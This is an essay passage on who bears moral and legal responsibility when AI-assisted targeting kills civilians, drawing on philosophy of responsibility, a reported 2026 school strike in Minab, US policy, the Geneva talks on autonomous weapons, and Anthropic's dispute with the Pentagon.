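Suppose the army removes a name from its list only if an analyst proposes it and a lawyer then agrees. The analyst sees a doubtful file and does nothing, and the man dies. She could not have guaranteed his removal, because the lawyer might have refused, and the lawyer could do nothing without a proposal. On this test, neither is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a case with the same structure, in which a prisoner on death row needs the support of both a clemency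 board and a state governor.

But the analyst could have ensured that somebody would be responsible. If she had proposed the removal, the man could have died only if the lawyer refused, and the lawyer would then have been responsible. Jiang and Naumov call the analyst "second-order responsible", meaning that she is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death. In longer chains, responsibility may first appear at the third or fourth order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed sequence, someone is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

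This result shows that there is always a person who meets the test, but not that she deserves blame. The test covers what she could have done but not whether she could have known that the man was not a fighter. It would also be odd to tell his family that the analyst's main fault was failing to make the lawyer responsible. The analyst should have proposed the removal because he might have been a civilian.

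The invented strike raises the opposite problem, because the general, the officer and the pilot could each have stopped it, so all three pass the test. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it can lead to a circle of blame, in which everyone blames someone else.

Changing the order can sometimes remove both problems. In one of their examples, Ann, Bob and Charles each wear a red, white or blue costume to a dance competition, and the judges disqualify them unless Ann's colour matches one of the men's. If they choose separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible if there isn't one.

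Ann then controls the result by herself, but responsibility can be this clear even when no one person makes every decision. Suppose a duty officer assigns each file to one of two reviewers, and that reviewer alone decides. Only the chosen reviewer, not the duty officer, can guarantee that a doubtful strike will be stopped, so exactly one person passes the test for each strike. This doesn't contradict Braham and van Hees, because several people being responsible for the same harm is different from people being responsible for different features of it.

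Checking a complicated process for such problems is hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that the general task belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast method, so an army couldn't expect a program to quickly check every procedure it might use.

### Whether the army itself is responsible

Christian List and Philip Pettit draw a different lesson from the discursive dilemma in *Group Agency* (2011). If a panel can reach a verdict that most of its members reject, the verdict seems to belong to the panel. They argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Such a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about its options and controls which one it takes. An army plausibly qualifies because it has intelligence staff, lawyers and procedures for changing its orders.

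In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Isaac Taylor concludes that this helps only a little when artificial intelligence takes part in a decision. Some accounts of collective responsibility don't fit these cases, and others fit but don't remove the problems that arise when no individual is responsible. The army can compensate the family of the man with the second-hand phone and change its threshold. But it can't feel remorse any more than Sparrow's robot can, and the people who did wrong may be happy to let it take the blame.

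Miller (2025) thinks responsibility can be collective and still belong only to individuals. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a roadside bomb. A drone crew studies close-up footage and correctly concludes that he is. The commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They share the aim of killing the man only if they know he is laying a bomb, which none of them could achieve alone. Each is therefore responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the killing. The operator remains responsible even though a superior has authority over him.

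In the invented strike, this account covers the general, the officer and the pilot, who relied on one another to kill fighters. An engineer who wrote a general-purpose program for sorting phone records may not have shared that aim. Miller would still hold designers and manufacturers partly responsible if they knew how unpredictable a weapon was, but it is less clear that they are responsible because they acted jointly with the army. He also distinguishes responsibility from blame, so the pilot may be jointly responsible for the death and still have a good excuse.

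Wood (2024), in a short reply to Taylor, warns against losing sight of how armies work. He argues that in almost every case, one or more people are obviously responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for what follows. It is sensible to start there, and to ask the invented general why he sent bombs to those houses before looking for a theory of group minds.

It can't be the whole answer, though. A general who ordered strikes after his staff had hidden the error rate is responsible for giving the order, but his staff may be much more to blame for the deaths. If investigators stop once they have found him responsible, they repeat the ritual Thompson describes.

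### When responsibility becomes an abstraction

Saying that an institution is responsible can be true and useful. But responsibility becomes an abstraction when people attribute it to "the system" or "the institution" and there is no one they can ask for reasons, blame, or get to act differently.

Suppose the invented army announces that it accepts responsibility as an institution, and a named general meets the family, explains how the score arose and raises the threshold. The responsibility is then concrete, even though nobody has resigned and perhaps nobody should. The same would be true after an accident that was nobody's fault, as long as someone had to explain it and could prevent the next one.

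Suppose the army announces that "the targeting process failed". The general has retired, the officer isn't allowed to discuss the case, and the engineers say the program is secret. The threshold stays at 80. The announcement might still be accurate, but it is no use to the family.

Official inquiries can produce the same effect without intending to. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said that it had not aimed to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. It found a "failure of imagination" and, as Thompson points out, said that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Critics objected that this let individuals escape blame. Thompson is mainly concerned that if nobody knows which officials failed to act and what stopped them, nobody can tell which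 jobs need to change. Many of the commission's recommendations assigned tasks to particular people, but they had little connection to its account of what had gone wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab whose building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives over 170.

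The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. Outdated targeting data may have led to it. As of late September the Pentagon had not released its full report, and most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* both summarise the same Bloomberg article about the inquiry, so neither independently confirms the other.

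The officials described many small failures and no single catastrophic decision. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Thompson's advice to describe failures narrowly turns the reported list into questions about people:

| Reported failure | What an investigator could ask |
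|---|---|
| The 2019 warning never reached the targeting database | Who knew that the systems were separate, and who could have connected them? |
| Some staff relied on software to notice old or inconsistent intelligence | Who told them that it would, or let them believe it? |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Who allowed the strike to go ahead without a review? |
| The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Who set that pace, and who approved this target under it? |

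The software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Zee News says it cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. At that scale, some mistakes are foreseeable. If, to use an invented rate, each of five independent steps were right 99.9% of the time, about five targets in 1,000 would still be wrong. No such calculation would excuse missing a school that operated openly and whose new walls and entrance were visible in satellite images.

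People familiar with the strike disagree less about the software than headlines suggest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards. Relying on a program to do a check is a human mistake, so both accounts fit officials' claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven.

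According to Zee News, Palantir denied responsibility for the data and for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and said nothing showed its software had failed. It may be right on both points. But if staff expected the software to find old intelligence, and Palantir says it was never meant to, then no one was in charge of a necessary check. After the strike, according to Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies. That doesn't prove the company should have built them earlier, though it is fair to ask whether anyone at the Pentagon had requested them.

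Officials have mostly directed the public's questions elsewhere. President Trump at first blamed Iran. He later said the strike was not deliberate and referred questions to Defense Secretary Hegseth, according to Amnesty International USA. The Pentagon said it was still investigating. In March, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether a person had verified the target, Common Dreams reported. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found there was still no final accounting. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. A White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record.

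Responsibility for the school can still be assigned to particular people, because the inquiry has apparently traced the failures in some detail and Congress can question those involved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command and ordered the investigation, told lawmakers in May that he was committed to transparency. If the published report describes only a series of failures and names no office that could have prevented them, it will have the same defect as the report on 11 September. The number of failures does not excuse any one of them, since correcting the database or reviewing the site might have been enough to save the children.

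In another case, the reasons for a strike may already be lost. An American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. According to Airwars, a senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. It now says it can't tell whether any particular strike relied on machine learning. If that is true, even an officer who wanted to explain the strike fully to the family could not tell them whether a machine had helped choose the target.

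## Fixing who will answer before the machine is used

If nobody recorded at the time whether a machine helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a later inquiry may never find out. It is hard to establish who is to blame for a machine-assisted killing partly because people ask only after somebody has died. An army can decide beforehand who will make each moral choice in the process, and require that person to sign for it and explain it afterwards. This is prospective responsibility, the kind a nurse has for checking the label before she gives an injection.

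### A name for each moral choice

For the invented strike, the assignments might look like this:

| Choice or duty | Who signs | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold of 80 | The general | The share of civilians on the list at 80 and at 90, where and when somebody measured it, and why he preferred 80 |
| Limit of 5 bystander deaths | The general | What advantage could justify 5 deaths, how earlier estimates compared with real tolls, and the total killed so far |
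| Data checks | The chief analyst | The known ways in which phone records mislead, what her team does about them, and whom she has warned |
| Approval | The officer | What he looked at besides the score, how long he took, and why he believed this man was a fighter |
| Power to halt | A commander outside the targeting team | The error rate at which strikes must stop, the latest test results, and any requests to stop |

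To fill in the first row honestly, the general would have to write something like "I chose 80 knowing that about one name in four is a civilian's". Few generals would want to sign that, so he might raise the threshold or ask for a better program. If he signs anyway, he can't say later that he didn't know how many of the names were likely to be civilians'.

Requiring someone to sign is fair only if they have the power, time and information to do the job. An army that makes the chief analyst sign for data she isn't allowed to change has created another moral crumple zone. Each signer therefore needs a right to refuse, and the record should include any refusals and the replies to them. Someone else's signature also doesn't excuse a pilot who ignores evidence at the scene that the target is wrong.

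The power to halt strikes works best if people decide what will trigger a halt while nobody is pressing them for targets. Suppose the army promises that at most 5% of the names on its list are wrong. Every month, investigators draw 50 names at random and check them against evidence other than phone records. If 7 or more are wrong, the strikes stop. This rule would stop the strikes about 1% of the time for a list with exactly 5% errors, and about 99% of the time for the invented list, on which 26% of the names are wrong. At five hours a name, the check takes 250 hours a month, less than full-time work for two people.

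Somebody would have to decide how to count the names that investigators can't confirm as fighters or civilians, and counting them all as fighters would repeat the army's mistake. But even a rough version of this check would probably have stopped the strikes before the officer opened the file on the man with the second-hand phone.

### What the law already supplies

Existing law contains parts of such a scheme. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, reviews new weapons under its own rules.

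A good review could reject a program that can't tell fighters from farmers. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only proposes targets falls under the article. A review usually takes place before anyone has chosen a threshold of 80 or a limit of 5 for a particular campaign, so the reviewer may approve a program that a general later uses recklessly.

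Command responsibility applies to the general more directly. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew of them, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Under the Protocol's narrower test, the superior must have known, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. A general who never receives the error rates is therefore safer from liability under the Protocol than one who does, which gives him a reason not to ask. He loses that advantage if he must receive the figures and sign for them every month.

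However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and the hypothetical strike may not involve one. The officer honestly believed that the man was a fighter, and a program can't commit a crime. A prosecutor could instead charge the general over his own orders, but courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians.

Armed forces can remove a commander for failures that would not justify a criminal conviction. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. The army could remove the hypothetical general on the same ground without proving a crime.

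Under the law of state responsibility, the family would not need to show which of several people had been careless. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and the Protocol makes it responsible for all the acts of its armed forces. The family would still need to show a breach, and an honest and reasonable mistake may not be one. They would also need somewhere to bring the claim. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity for acts of war, so the family would mostly depend on their own government to pursue it.

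### Liability without fault

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for such harm even when no individual is at fault. Her 2016 argument concerned autonomous weapons, which she compared to dangerous activities such as blasting, where the law makes a company pay for the damage however careful it was. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war in general. Space law already has a similar rule under a 1972 convention, which makes a state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it was careless.

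Suppose the invented state had to pay $100,000 for every civilian it killed. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 15,790 people to the list, of whom 9,000 are fighters and 6,790 are civilians listed by mistake. If the army bombed all of them at home and each strike also killed four neighbours, 63,160 neighbours would die too, and the state would owe about $7 billion. A finance minister might then question whether killing 9,000 more fighters was worth the money, even if lawyers had failed to stop the strikes.

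The $100,000 figure is another moral number that somebody has to choose. If it is too low, a rich state may treat it as a fee and carry on. The scheme would also give an army a financial reason to record dead civilians as fighters, so somebody outside the army would have to decide which of the dead were civilians. Still, the scheme would compensate the family in the case that criminal law handles worst, where everyone took reasonable care but the wrong person was killed.

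### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. The department first issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Systems must also pass realistic tests. According to a department summary, anyone who authorises, directs or operates one must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

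"Appropriate" doesn't specify how much judgment people must exercise or when. War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that the important judgment is the one people make when they authorise force before deploying the weapon. That works for the captain whose torpedo can meet only enemy submarines, but it is much less reassuring when a general releases drones over a city for a month.

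The directive, which is the policy people most often cite as the safeguard, also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. It would cover a sentry gun, but probably not the program that scored the man with the second-hand phone, because that program fires nothing, even though it did most to cause his death.

America's allies use similar language. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Officers can't test a procedure against any of these phrases until somebody decides what is appropriate for a particular weapon in a particular place, and the record should name that person too.

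American practice may be moving away from case-by-case approval. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the document as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future wars might require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes current practice, so it can be consistent with the doctrine's description of future systems.

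Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, mentions a presidential memorandum from early June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report setting out the elements of a possible agreement. The report was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

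The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report for diplomats the following week. In an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he describes control and human judgment as necessary for complying with the law of armed conflict. He said the report specifies how people exercise them, and that people must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The report also contains measures on responsibility and accountability. Italy's delegate added that control can be direct or indirect.

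Some states had already limited what they were agreeing to. In another United Nations transcript, from the day of the adoption, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had praised a draft that called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". But Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been lost, so the draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgment. France said that states still needed to discuss how to implement accountability in practice, and both France and the United States said the same about reviewing weapons after they are modified.

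The chair also explained that the report covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A weapon may fall outside the definition if people pick out the particular enemy formation it attacks. Naming only a category of target and leaving the system to determine which objects to attack does not exclude it. The drone that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would therefore be covered if the Ukrainian account is right, but the programs behind the invented strike would not, because they do not attack anyone themselves.

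The member states met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Reuters reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would resolve nothing and that many national interpretations would undermine the law. The Red Cross stresses that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet isn't (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

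Russia was the most determined opponent of binding rules. In September its delegate said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

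Campaigners say the big military powers resist a treaty because they want to be free to develop such weapons. That is probably part of the reason, but a state may also doubt that an enemy would comply.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and to receive the experts' report on it in 2028, but left open whether the instrument will be binding. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak). Countries that wanted a treaty gave way in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

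An army that wants named people to answer for its use of autonomous weapons can therefore start from some agreed language, though no new treaty will compel it to act for at least two years. It could adopt most of the table above immediately, because nothing in the table depends on which agreements Russia signs.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to settle in advance what its product may be used for. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over two limits in Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

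Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. But he said today's models were not reliable enough to power them and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability.

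The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use. It wanted permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, and it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Defense Secretary Hegseth then announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court.

The department has a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a government, but most of them have no say in a company's terms of use, which the company might change for commercial reasons in the middle of a war. Anthropic's better argument is that the maker of a model may know more than any general about how it fails. An engineer who expects a product to kill the wrong people has a duty not to supply it for killing, whoever has the authority to order it.

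"All lawful purposes" also leaves somebody else to choose the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths. But Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have helped the man with the second-hand phone either, because an officer approved that strike. A supplier worried about such cases would have to set conditions on the review, such as a minimum time or a published error rate, and an army would probably resist those even more.

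### What records can secure

Filler thinks machines could make commanders easier to hold to account. People under stress have always made decisions based on bad information, fear and unreliable memories, and nobody could fully reconstruct those decisions afterwards. A computer can keep a detailed record of what went into a decision and which options were rejected. In his view, any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology.

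Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log of the invented strike would show 83 points, 4 expected deaths and 40 seconds. The 40 seconds would be strong evidence that the officer had not reviewed the file carefully, but recording them would not make the general answer for setting up the process that way. He also warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and official procedures let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not really theirs.

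Records can help with this. An officer with 200 files to clear will soon learn to tick the box marked "independent evidence reviewed". If he has to describe the evidence instead, he can't complete the record as easily, and an inspector can later compare what he wrote with the evidence that was available. But a dishonest unit can invent evidence, and a government can classify the whole file.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has a deeper objection. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) argued that ethics was disappearing from warfare as artificial intelligence became part of its basic infrastructure. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) examines the phrase "responsible AI" and traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. In her view, being responsible means answering to other people,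 and everyone affected by an act of force must count as a human being rather than a data point.

She thinks talk of responsible AI loses this relation. It turns the question into whether a system meets legal and technical requirements, and an army can meet all of them without considering the people it kills. She calls efforts to build responsibility into design and policy important, but points out that what is lawful is not always ethical. One such effort is *Responsible by Design* (2025) by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government launched.

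The table for the invented strike is open to Schwarz's criticism, because everyone in it works for the army, every record goes to someone else in the army, and the man's family don't appear. The army could fix part of this by naming, before the first strike, an officer who must meet the relatives of anyone killed by mistake and an outside body that may read the file. Schwarz might reply that meeting the bereaved can become another formality, and she would be right that no rule can make a general care about the people on his list.

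But caring without a procedure can fail them too. An officer who sincerely grieved for the man still couldn't tell his family why he had scored 83. The monthly check of 50 names would have protected the man even if the investigators had found it tedious and done it only for compliance.

Schwarz's objection is harder to answer when it concerns the amount of violence. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Suppose an army with the bad list carries out 100 strikes, 26 of them aimed at civilians. It then adopts every safeguard, reduces the share of wrong names to 5%, and feels confident enough to carry out 1,000 strikes, 50 of them aimed at civilians. If each strike kills four neighbours, those deaths rise from 400 to 4,000, even though every strike could have been properly signed off. An army can record the running total and name someone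 with the power to stop the campaign, but that person still has to judge when to do so.
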